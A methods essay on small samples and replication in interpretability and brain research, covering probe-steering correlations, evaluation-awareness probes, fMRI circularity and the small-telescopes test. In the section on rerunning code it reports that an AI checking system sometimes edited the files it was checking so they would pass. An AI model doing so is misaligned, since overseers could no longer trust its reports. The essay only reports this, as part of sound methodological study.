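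Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied this kind of statistical model to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of mathematical ability. Its creators took 100 school maths questions and wrote 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 language models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 open models, treating each question and its variants as one cluster. Tested individually, only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The other 12 may also have been affected, because a cluster-based test on 100 questions can miss small declines. However, the 25 declines originally reported were all measured on the same 100 questions and their variants, so they aren't independent confirmations.

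The usual reply to Clark, which R-bloggers makes, is that treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error. If a company monitors a model for exactly twelve concepts, those twelve are the whole population, and the claim does not need to hold for any others. Someone who compares two particular models may likewise treat the models as fixed and the questions as a sample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question when they have answered the same questions, so that the inference is based on the questions rather than the few models.

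The reply is correct, but it supports only claims about the items tested. The researcher's conclusion in the constructed example is about concepts in general. Treating her concepts as random in the statistical model doesn't make them a random sample. If she picked them by hand, the model's estimates will apply to the population of concepts she tends to pick.

### Prompt wording as part of the sample

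Researchers also sample when they choose how to word a prompt, and they often use only one wording. Several groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. They take the average activations for prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and score how well the resulting direction separates new examples of the two kinds. Two studies correlated this score with model size and found opposite signs.

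Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings for each side of the contrast, kept the task text fixed, and tested all 36 combinations on four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15.

Chance alone could produce that range, because with four models and no true relationship, every value of *r* between −1 and 1 is equally likely. As a more informative check, each combination's trend was recomputed on separate halves of the test examples. The trends from the two halves agreed closely (reliability 0.87), so the differences between wordings were not just noise from the examples. Two other model families, with six and four sizes, also gave correlations of both signs.

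Noël then split the variance in the scores by source, and differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. With one wording, a comparison between the models had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test examples would raise this only to 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, because different wordings rank the models differently. These estimates come from only four models, and Noël designed the wordings instead of sampling them from published work. Reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, so the exact numbers don't transfer, but all are far below the conventional target of 0.80.

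The examples labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as ordinary use were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could separate them almost perfectly, so a high score on these examples may reflect the format of a prompt and have little to do with whether a model recognizes a test.

### When the second set differs in kind

A correlation can also change because the new items come from a different population. Suppose two equally large groups of concepts have the same spread and the same correlation *r*ᵥᵥ within each group, but their averages differ by *dₓ* standard deviations on one measure and *d*ᵧ on the other. The correlation over both groups together is

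$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{r_w+d_xd_y/4}{\sqrt{(1+d_x^2/4)(1+d_y^2/4)}}$$

where *r*ᵥᵥ appears as *r* with the subscript *w*. The table gives four constructed cases.

| Correlation within each group | Difference in probe accuracy | Difference in steering effect | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| −0.50 | 3 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 1 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 2 | −2 | −0.15 |

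In the first case, the original twelve concepts could be six concrete ones that score high on both measures and six abstract ones that score low on both. The correlation of 0.69 is real for that mixture, but it would disappear if a colleague added only concrete concepts and analyzed them separately. The second and fourth cases are examples of Simpson's paradox, in which the trend in the combined data is the opposite of the trend within every group.

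The third case could also explain the drop in the constructed replication. If the colleague's texts made concepts slightly easier to read but slightly harder to steer, her twelve concepts could have a correlation of 0.70, the same as the original ones, and the pooled correlation would still fall to about 0.35. The earlier conclusion that the new concepts show almost no correlation depended on the two sets having the same averages and spread. She should therefore calculate the correlation for each set separately and plot the sets in different colours.

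The new concepts may also differ on a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of the relationship. Suppose probe accuracy predicts steering only for concepts that a single word can express, and the original twelve were all single-word concepts. If the colleague's twelve all need a phrase, the true correlation among them is zero, and the pooled correlation is 0.35 if the two sets have the same averages and spread. Nobody could have found the moderator in the original data, because it didn't vary there. Prompt format may have been such a moderator in Billa's less uniform set of concept families.

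Długosz and colleagues found a similar difference in GSM-Symbolic, whose variants tended to contain larger numbers than the original questions, contrary to what the benchmark's creators had claimed. When they controlled for number size, the decline was no longer significant in half of the models that had shown one. Harder arithmetic may explain much of the drop in those models.

It is easy to propose a moderator after a failed replication and harder to show that it matters. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, divide the gap between an original experiment and its replication into four parts:

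- sampling variability, including publication bias;
- differences in measured background characteristics;
- differences in measured intermediate steps, such as whether students did the reading that an intervention encouraged;
- everything else.

In one simulated example, encouraging students to read before class raised a test score by 3.05 points in the original study and 0.65 in the replication. The intervention was carried out less effectively in the replication, and the reading helped mainly students who had taken calculus. Everyone in the original study had taken it, but only about half in the replication had. Age was the only background characteristic on record. Matching the two samples on age would have increased the expected gap between the two results, because the students in the replication who had taken calculus were mostly the older ones.

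Jin and colleagues then examined real pairs of behavioural experiments and found little evidence that measured differences between the samples explained the gaps in results. In one pair, students who moved their eyes from side to side while recalling a video answered 1.14 fewer questions correctly in the original study, but only 0.09 fewer in the replication. The replicators suggested that higher depression scores in their sample might be responsible, but adjusting for depression and several other factors made little or no difference.

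Small sets of concepts make moderators especially hard to test. Even if the correlation were 0.70 across the original twelve constructed concepts and exactly zero across the twelve new ones, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.07.

### One object among eight

Mixed subgroups occurred in a real study of indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in circuit research. In this task, a model reads a sentence such as "After Tom and Anna left the library, Tom handed the book to" and has to continue with "Anna". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave 300 such prompts to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They varied the names, the places, the sentence template and the object. Each object was one of eight that earlier research had treated as interchangeable.

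The model failed on 61 prompts. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the activity of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features on failed and successful prompts, and 146 differed significantly after a Holm–Bonferroni correction. The feature with the largest difference was about 56 times as active on failures, and its automatically generated label referred to cryptographic keys.

That feature was active only on the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects. These counts give a correlation of about 0.76 between the word and failure, so any feature that merely detects "keys" will look like a strong predictor of failure.

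At first, the researchers thought that the feature for encryption keys responded to household keys by mistake and disrupted the task. They tested this in three ways:

- They removed the feature's contribution from the activations. If it caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen, but it went from 6.7% to 4.4%, a change of one prompt.
- They predicted failure from the raw activations, without the autoencoder. This worked as well as using the 100 features that differed most.
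- They generated the prompts with five random seeds. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but the original feature ranked first in only one of the five runs.

The removal test covered one feature at one layer, so it rules out only the simplest version of the explanation. Several features may carry the same signal, or the problem may arise in an earlier layer. When the researchers left out the "keys" prompts, only 5 features remained significant, partly because just 19 failures were left to analyse.

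The effect of "the keys" on this model is well supported, but the explanation that the model fails because the word is ambiguous is based on only one word. New seeds produce new prompts from the same eight objects, so they can't test that explanation. "The ball", another of the eight, also has a second meaning, but no object other than "the keys" had a failure rate above 16.2%. A better test would use a few dozen objects, some with ambiguous names and some without, and count each object as one item.

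### From one model to another

In an audit of one model, the model is fixed. If researchers want to know only how GPT-2 small works, this is the same legitimate choice as monitoring exactly twelve concepts. Trott argues, however, that interpretability usually aims at general claims, and offers a framework for deciding when to expect a mechanism from one model in another. It defines a model by its architecture, its initial random weights and its training data, and lists five respects in which mechanisms in two models may correspond:

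- Functional: components in both models do the same job.
- Developmental: the components emerge at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they appear in the same layer or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Two circuits need only functional correspondence to count as the same, but the other four kinds of correspondence make a general claim more precise. For instance, "layer 15 carries this information" and "the middle layers carry it" are different predictions about the next model.

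Trott demonstrated the framework with attention heads, the components that let a model use information from other tokens. A 1-back head attends to the token immediately before the current one. Trott measured 1-back attention at 16 points in training in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine random seeds per size. All the models were trained on the same data. In every size, strong 1-back attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In larger models, it appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

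The location of 1-back heads was less consistent than the timing of their emergence. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and correspondence between model sizes was low. A claim about when these heads emerge is therefore more likely to hold for another seed than a claim about where they emerge.

Training curves correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. These values exaggerate the similarity, because any two curves that start low and rise to a plateau will correlate strongly. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence that the curves are similar. Trott also measured only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study doesn't show that the heads serve the same function in different models.

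Generalization is difficult to study because developers rarely release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott acknowledges this and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes. The difficulty doesn't make the question less important, and researchers can start with open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. They also don't need every kind of data for every claim. For example, a study of where a mechanism appears can do without training checkpoints.

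This reply justifies starting with the models that exist, but it doesn't make them a broader sample. Nine seeds of one Pythia model are nine observations of how that design can turn out when trained, but they count as much closer to one observation for a claim about language models in general.

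## Small samples in brain research

Brain researchers also look for correlations in small samples, often of fewer than twenty people. They measure activity or structure in part of each person's brain, give the same people a questionnaire or a task, and test whether the two scores are correlated. Since 2009 they have argued publicly about these correlations and retested some of them.

### Correlations that looked too high

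Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Each image consists of 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes called voxels. In studies of emotion and personality, researchers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. In one study, 13 people played a game designed to make them feel rejected, and the distress they reported correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

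In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) used the attenuation formula to argue that many correlations reported between brain activity and questionnaire scores were implausibly high. They put the reliability of these measures at no more than about 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the true values correlated perfectly, the recorded scores should correlate at only about 0.74. One small study can exceed this ceiling by chance. If the population correlation were 0.74, a sample of 13 people would give 0.88 or more about 9% of the time. But many of the 274 significant correlations that Vul and colleagues collected from 55 articles were above the ceiling.

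They then asked the researchers behind each article how they had calculated the correlation, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated the questionnaire with every voxel separately, kept the voxels with the strongest correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. This is circular analysis, with thousands of voxels in place of 30 layers. Vul and colleagues did the same with simulated noise for 10 people and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations with convincing scatter plots. Readers can spot one extreme person in a scatter plot, but they can't tell from it that the researcher chose voxels whose noise happened to correlate with the questionnaire.

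Circular analysis can also create a difference between groups. One study found that jealousy correlated with activity in one brain region at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, and in another region at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked one region for its correlation in men and the other for its correlation in women, which inflated only the 0.88 in each pair.

Several of the criticized researchers objected. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step test, and that the published correlations only described its results. They also simulated typical sample sizes and found that noise alone rarely produced large correlations. They estimated the bias at about 0.12 using the survey's data. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly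 High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, complained that the call for researchers to retract or restate results cast suspicion on sound methods.

Both sides accepted that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation isn't zero and still exaggerate its size. They disagreed about how large the exaggeration was and whether anyone had taken the sizes seriously. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009), Vul and colleagues quoted an article co-written by Lieberman that attributed 74% of the variance in a measure to brain activity and only 16% to a questionnaire. They also pointed out that the noise simulation had used 18 people, whereas the studies that found correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16.

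The estimate of 0.12 came from comparing circular correlations with non-circular ones, but the significance filter had probably inflated the non-circular ones too. Reanalysing the original data without circularity would measure the bias better. Vul and colleagues knew of only one such reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to 0.56, so the share of variance explained dropped from 66% to 31%. We can't infer the typical bias from one case.

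### Low power without circularity

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed low power. In his example, a researcher chooses ten brain regions in advance and tests each on 20 people, using a significance threshold of 0.005 to correct for the ten tests. If the true correlation is 0.40 in every region, each test has only 13% power. A correlation has to reach 0.60 to be significant, and the significant ones average 0.69. They are inflated even though the procedure is not circular. The stricter threshold reduces false positives but inflates the significant estimates further.

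The survey data fit this account, since larger studies reported weaker correlations. Vul and colleagues found this trend to be about as strong among non-circular studies as among circular ones. Yarkoni also describes two studies by one research group on a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. With 14 people, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.84 across conditions. With 53 people, the correlation was −0.28, which was still significant but less than half as strong as the weakest of the original correlations.

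Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013), in *Power failure*, estimated statistical power across neuroscience more broadly. They treated the pooled estimate from each of 49 meta-analyses as the true effect and calculated each individual study's chance of detecting it. The median power was 21%. A test of a correlation across twelve items has the same power if the true correlation is about 0.37.

Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the 730 studies behind that figure and found that they fell into several distinct groups. Power varied widely between subfields and was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect. If the true effect is close to zero, power is close to 5% however many people take part, so the 21% median is low partly because some studies looked for effects that may not exist. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* avoids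 this problem by assuming the same effect sizes for every study. In cognitive neuroscience, median power was 11% for a small effect, 40% for a medium one and 70% for a large one.

### Seventeen correlations, retested

*A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations* (Boekel, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2015) retested 17 correlations from five published studies. One of these studies had found that people with more grey matter in the left amygdala have more Facebook friends. Before looking at any data, the team published its methods online and sent them to the original researchers, who agreed to the plan and supplied maps of the exact brain regions. Because the regions and the expected direction of each correlation were fixed, the team didn't have to search the whole brain again. The participants were 36 students who had already taken part in a scanning study.

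The team used Bayes factors to test whether the data favoured a correlation in the predicted direction or no such correlation. For 16 of the 17 correlations, the data favoured no correlation. The Bayes factors for these ranged from below 3, which Boekel and colleagues call anecdotal evidence, to above 10, which they call strong. They later found that they had analysed an extra image, added by the scanner's software, as if it were a measurement. According to the *Corrigendum to “A purely confirmatory replication study of structural brain-behavior correlations”* (2017), they recalculated five of the correlations and reached the same conclusions.

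The 16 failures out of 17 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a retest with 36 people could easily miss modest effects. By Fisher's approximation, a one-sided significance test on a sample that size would detect a true correlation of 0.30 only about 55% of the time. The 17 results also come from the same students, and the team had selected studies with short behavioural tests. It had to drop four others, three because of problems with the region maps. The fourth concerned political orientation, and no student chose a position on the conservative half of the five-point scale. With so little variation, any correlation would have been hard to find.

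*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* later took up that question with a pre-registered retest. The researchers also searched half of the data for further correlations, registered what they found, and tested it on the other half. They found a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex in the first half, but it didn't hold up in the second.

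*Empirical examination of the replicability of associations between brain structure*, a larger study, used two big independent samples and again found very poor reproducibility. The correlations matched in direction more often than in significance, which suggests that some of the effects are real but very weak.

### Why some brain studies need thousands of people

Brain-wide association studies look for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their cognition or psychiatric symptoms. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Studies need samples this large if the true correlations are tiny. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 with 80% power requires about 3,100 people, even before correcting for searching many brain regions.

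Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the sample size needed depends on the kind of analysis. Testing each location separately ignores information spread across the brain. A multivariate model combines many locations into one prediction, and they argue that such models can replicate with moderate samples. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, point to study design as another way to improve replicability. Design matters partly because, according to the range formula, a sample that varies more on one measure will show a stronger correlation with the other.

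Interpretability researchers therefore can't adopt "thousands" as a target sample size. The correlations they study may be much stronger than those between brain measurements and behaviour, and if so, far fewer items are enough.

### A landmark correlation with ten data points

In 2005, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas reported evidence that readers predict the sound of an upcoming word as well as its meaning. They used the English rule that "a" comes before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", most people expect "a kite". If readers have predicted "kite", then "an" should surprise them before they see the noun.

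The researchers measured predictability by asking other people to continue the sentences, and 86% continued this one with "a". They recorded the N400, a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The N400 is smaller when the word is easier to process. The more predictable the article was, the smaller the N400, with a correlation of 0.68 at one electrode.

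Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, describe how the original researchers calculated that number. Thirty-two people read 80 sentences each, which gave 2,560 recordings. The researchers sorted these into ten bins by predictability, averaged each bin, and correlated the ten averages, so the correlation had a sample size of 10. Its 95% interval, 0.09 to 0.92, is exactly what Fisher's formula gives for ten points. Each bin counted as one point, although the least predictable bin held 37.5% of the recordings and the most predictable about 4%.

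Averaging removes most of the noise within each bin, so a tiny effect can produce a strong correlation between the averages. In a constructed example with 2,560 independent recordings in ten equal bins, a correlation of 0.05 between single recordings becomes about 0.6 between the bin averages. An interpretability researcher could produce the same effect by sorting thousands of prompts into ten levels of probe confidence and averaging within each level. The correlation would be correct for the ten averages, but a reader might mistake it for a strong relationship between individual prompts.

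The original effect was not significant when DeLong and her colleagues treated predictability as a category instead of a continuous scale, and their 2005 paper didn't mention this. They also had at least three unpublished datasets without a significant correlation for the articles "a" and "an". By the time of the retest, the paper had 766 citations.

Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories and pre-registered two analyses. The first used the original ten bins within each laboratory. For the articles, no laboratory found the expected correlation at the electrodes where DeLong's team had reported it, and most found a trend in the opposite direction. The second analysis kept every recording separate and treated both people and sentences as random samples. In this analysis, going from a completely unpredictable article to a completely predictable one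 changed the response by an estimated 0.29 microvolts (95% interval −0.08 to 0.67). The original effect was about 1.25 microvolts, which Nieuwland's team read off a published graph.

The same experiment found a clear effect for nouns (2.22 microvolts), so the equipment and analysis could detect effects of predictability. In a further test, participants' brains responded clearly to errors such as "an kite", which shows that participants were sensitive to the a/an rule.

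DeLong's team objected that Nieuwland and colleagues had left the original filler sentences out of the retest and had used a different period to correct for earlier brain activity. DeLong's original article had mentioned neither. Nieuwland and colleagues reran the analysis with the longer period, and the estimate fell to 0.14 microvolts. They also argued that leaving out the fillers should, if anything, have encouraged readers to predict.

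Another group, Yan and colleagues, wanted a less literal repetition, so they reanalysed the new data using the logarithm of predictability and found a small significant effect (p = 0.015). *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* supports a logarithmic relationship, though for a different measure. But the logarithm also strengthened an apparent effect just before the article appeared, when no real effect was possible. Yan and colleagues also chose this analysis after the results were available, so it needs to be tested on new data.

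The two groups nearly agree on the size of the effect. Both think it may be above zero, and the retest makes it very unlikely that the effect is as large as first reported. FORRT's replication record for *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity* lists the outcome only as "failed", which doesn't distinguish a smaller effect from no effect. The result also doesn't show that readers make no predictions. "An" doesn't rule out "kite", because the sentence could continue with "an old kite", and in large collections of English text a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about a third of the time.

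### The case for studying a few people closely

Some psychologists think the call for larger samples misses the main problem. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that more participants won't fix weak measurement, weak theories or poor control over sources of error. They defend experiments that take many measurements from a few people and treat each person as a separate replication. In their simulations of response-time experiments, this design had high power, while the large-sample design had less and gave results that were harder to interpret. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* cites a successful example of such research, the forgetting curve, which Hermann Ebbinghaus established in the nineteenth century by testing his own memory. Normand (2016), in *Less Is More*, likewise recommends intensive study of individuals over comparisons between groups.

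Suppose a distraction slows a person's responses by 20 milliseconds, and single responses have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. With 40 responses in each condition, the estimated slowdown has a standard error of about 45 milliseconds, so one person's data are nearly useless. With 4,000 responses in each condition, the standard error falls to about 4.5 milliseconds, and each person's data are convincing on their own, so a study of four people provides four replications.

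*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* warns that underpowered studies usually exaggerate the real effects they detect. This is a serious objection to testing a few people briefly, but a much weaker one when thousands of measurements per person allow the effect in each to be measured precisely.

In a passage quoted in *Replications in Comparative Cognition*, Smith and Little, who defend small samples, say that psychology should mainly study relationships within individuals and that estimating population parameters is arguably secondary. A correlation across people is a population parameter, so their argument does not support a brain–behaviour correlation from a dozen participants.

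### What a few items can establish about a network

In some ways, neural networks suit this approach better than people do. Unlike a person, a network with fixed weights doesn't get tired or remember the previous trial, so it can process the same prompt again from the same starting point. A researcher can remove one component, leave everything else unchanged and compare the outputs. If the network runs deterministically, the difference on that prompt is the effect of the removal, with no noise to average out. She can also steer one concept at twenty strengths and plot how the output changes.

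Repeating the same prompt exactly doesn't provide new evidence, so the measurements have to use different prompts and wordings. A second copy of the same network doesn't count as a second participant either.

One well-studied case can establish that something exists. In Billa's model, a probe read a property accurately at layers where steering had no effect, which is enough to show that a readable property isn't always steerable. If a researcher finds such a case by searching two hundred concepts, she should confirm it on new prompts, but she doesn't need a second concept. A single item can also support a causal claim about itself. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" feature, accuracy didn't improve, so they learned that removing that feature alone wasn't enough to restore performance in that model.

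A few items can support a modest general claim if the researcher picked them at random and measured each one well. Suppose she draws twelve concepts at random from a large inventory and shows convincingly that steering works for every one. She can then be 95% confident that it works for at least 78% of the inventory, because if the share were lower, all twelve would succeed less than 5% of the time. With four concepts, the figure is only 47%. The calculation doesn't apply to concepts she picked by hand.

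A correlation across concepts is different because measuring each concept better reduces attenuation but doesn't add data points. Even with perfect measurements, the interval around the constructed correlation of 0.70 would be as wide as before.

The researcher could also study a single concept by training the model further until the concept becomes easier to read, then checking whether it also becomes easier to steer. This would come closer to testing cause and effect than the correlation does, although the extra training might change other things too. The result might also differ from the pattern across concepts, just as a typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up, yet fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones. To use probe accuracy for choosing which concepts to steer, the researcher needs to know how it varies with steerability across concepts, which requires testing more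 of them.

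## When a replication has failed

In the constructed example, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect fell from 0.70 to 0.35 when the colleague added twelve concepts. This drop doesn't establish that the replication failed, though many readers would say it did, because 0.35 is the wrong number to judge by and twelve new concepts are too few to tell.

### Kinds of replication

People use the word "replication" for several different checks:

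- Rerunning the code: someone repeats the original analysis on the original data.
- Direct replication: someone repeats the original procedure on the same model with fresh items, meaning items that played no part in finding the original result.
- Conceptual replication: someone tests the same claim with a different model, measure or procedure.
- Expansion: someone adds new items to the original ones and recalculates the correlation over the whole set.

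If rerunning the code gives a different number, the original report contains a mistake or leaves out a choice made in the analysis. If a direct replication finds no correlation, the original result may have been a fluke or may hold only for the original items. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because the claim may hold for the original model but not for the new one.

Even a direct replication changes something. A colleague who tests fresh concepts has to write new texts, and no rule determines which texts are equivalent to the old ones. FORRT's *Execution of Replications*, a guide written mainly for psychologists, gives the example of a fifty-year-old humour study, whose replication may need different jokes to make people laugh. The guide recommends reporting every such change and adding controls that show whether the method worked.

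Original authors often blame a failure on these changes. The evidence FORRT collects is mixed. In one project, original authors commented on the plans for repeating ten earlier replications, and the revised versions gave almost the same effect sizes. In research on social priming, however, the strongest predictor of a successful replication was having an original author on the team.

### Rerunning the code

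Rerunning someone else's code often goes wrong. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had repeated a published study, ten in which an agent had explored an open question, and ten written by people.

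One of the agents looked for the circuit that a model uses to predict acronyms, and reported a correlation of 0.66 to support its answer. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The original code had calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, while MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The report didn't mention the 20-example limit, and the human reviewer missed the problem.

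The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 would not have been a concern if 0.72 had come from fresh examples. Treated as an ordinary correlation, 0.66 over 20 examples has a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.85, and the full dataset gave the stronger result. But repeating an analysis on the same data should give the same number, so even a small discrepancy can reveal an undisclosed choice. Stopping at 20 examples may have been a harmless way to save time, but the same freedom lets a researcher stop wherever the correlation looks best.

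MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found, and reported 51 more. It agreed with the reviewers on over 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. The human reviews are a weak standard for comparison, though, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one of them looked at each project. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but that isn't an estimate for published papers, since AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. In early tests, the system sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass.

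*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates research from hypothesis to verification. To test how reliably it runs experiments, Wang, Fang and colleagues had it reproduce 16 existing papers. When the system does new research, it checks whether each supported conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model. If a conclusion doesn't survive, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again, until the result is robust enough or the budget runs out. Because the system can retry until a conclusion passes, a conclusion that does pass still needs a test on data the system never used.

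### Pooled and fresh correlations

An expanded set can't provide an independent test, because half of its data are the data that suggested the claim. Suppose the original and fresh sets are the same size and have the same averages and variances. The covariance over both sets together is then the average of the two separate covariances, while the variances stay as they were. The pooled correlation is therefore

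$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{r_{\text{original}}+r_{\text{fresh}}}{2}$$

If the correlation is 0.70 for the original twelve constructed concepts and 0.35 for all twenty-four, then it is 2 × 0.35 − 0.70 = 0.00 for the twelve new ones. If the two sets have different averages or variances, calculating the new correlation requires the raw scores.

The original items can make a pooled correlation significant even when the fresh ones show almost no correlation. With twenty-four concepts, a correlation must reach 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, and the constructed set would reach that if the correlation among its twelve fresh concepts were only 0.11. If the true correlation were zero, twelve fresh concepts would give 0.11 or more about 37% of the time. A colleague who added fresh concepts to the original set and tested the pooled correlation would therefore appear to confirm a false claim more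 than a third of the time.

Averaging the two correlations on Fisher's scale, as in a meta-analysis, gives 0.41 and has the same problem. Held (2019) points out in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* that a meta-analysis accepts both results as they stand, whereas a replication is meant to test whether the original result should be accepted.

### What a zero from twelve fresh concepts means

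The new correlation of 0.00 is not significant, but that alone does not show that the replication failed. With twelve concepts, a significance test would miss a true correlation of 0.50 most of the time.

A better question is whether the fresh result differs from the original one. On Fisher's scale, the original correlation is 0.867 and the fresh one is 0, each with a variance of 1/9, so

$$z=\frac{0.867-0}{\sqrt{\tfrac19+\tfrac19}}=1.84$$

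This gives the p-value of 0.07 mentioned earlier, so the two halves do not differ significantly.

A prediction interval gives the same answer and is easier to read. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a correlation from a brain-stimulation experiment, explains that such an interval gives a range for the next estimate of the correlation, not for the true value. It is wider than a confidence interval because the next estimate has its own sampling error. For twelve fresh concepts, the interval is 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.471, which converts to correlations from −0.06 to 0.95. The fresh correlation of 0.00 is just inside this range.

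That interval is too wide to be a serious test. If the true correlation were zero, 57% of replications with twelve concepts would still fall inside it. The paper on brain stimulation says that 95 of 100 replications would fall within a 95% prediction interval, but that is only the average over many original studies. For any one original study, the share depends on how close its estimate was to the true value.

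The method works better with larger samples. *Prediction Interval* uses the example of a correlation of 0.35 found in 100 people and tested again in 200. The calculation on Fisher's scale gives a range of about 0.12 to 0.54, so a replication correlation of zero would be clearly inconsistent with the original.

Hedges and Schauer show that a test for a difference between two studies always has less power than either study had to detect the effect. Suppose the original twelve constructed concepts came from a population with a true correlation of 0.70, and the fresh twelve from one with a true correlation of zero. The original study would have had a 74% chance of a significant result, but the comparison would have only a 45% chance of detecting the difference. Hedges and Schauer conclude that a single replication will rarely be decisive unless both studies have unusually high power, such as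 98%.

Both the difference test and the prediction interval also assume that nobody selected the original result for being significant, which is seldom realistic. *Evaluation of replication success* examines 225 pairs of studies from SCORE, a large replication project, and 216 of the originals had reported a significant effect. It therefore evaluates how each method performs when the original has already passed a significance test. Selecting originals for significance tends, by itself, to make replications look weaker than their originals.

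The constructed replication is inconclusive. Its results on new concepts don't support a link between probe accuracy and steering, but they are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.57.

### The small-telescopes test

Simonsohn proposed a more useful definition in *Small telescopes* (2015): a replication fails when it indicates that the true effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. In the analogy behind the title, if a large telescope finds nothing where someone with a small one reported a planet, the planet may still exist, but the small telescope probably didn't show it.

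Simonsohn's benchmark is the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. With twelve concepts, a correlation is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero on Fisher's scale. A study has a one-in-three chance of passing that threshold if the true value lies 0.44 standard errors below it. The standard error is 0.333, so the true value is (1.96 − 0.44) × 0.333 = 0.507, which converts to a correlation of 0.47.

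The replicator then tests whether the fresh correlation is significantly below 0.47. With twelve fresh concepts, a correlation of zero is 1.52 standard errors below 0.47 (one-sided p = 0.06), so the replicator cannot exclude 0.47. With thirty, the standard error falls to 1/√27 and a correlation of zero is 2.63 standard errors below (p = 0.004), which is enough to exclude it.

According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, Simonsohn argues that a replication has failed only if its p-value is above 0.05 and it also shows that the effect is too small for the original study to have detected. With thirty new concepts, a correlation below 0.19 would show this, one above 0.36 would itself be significant, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

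A larger replication can also find a real effect that is smaller than the benchmark. With 100 new concepts, a correlation of 0.25 would be significantly above zero and significantly below the benchmark of 0.47. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* allows for such mixed results. The researcher would have been right that probe accuracy and steering are correlated, but her twelve concepts would have been poor evidence for it.

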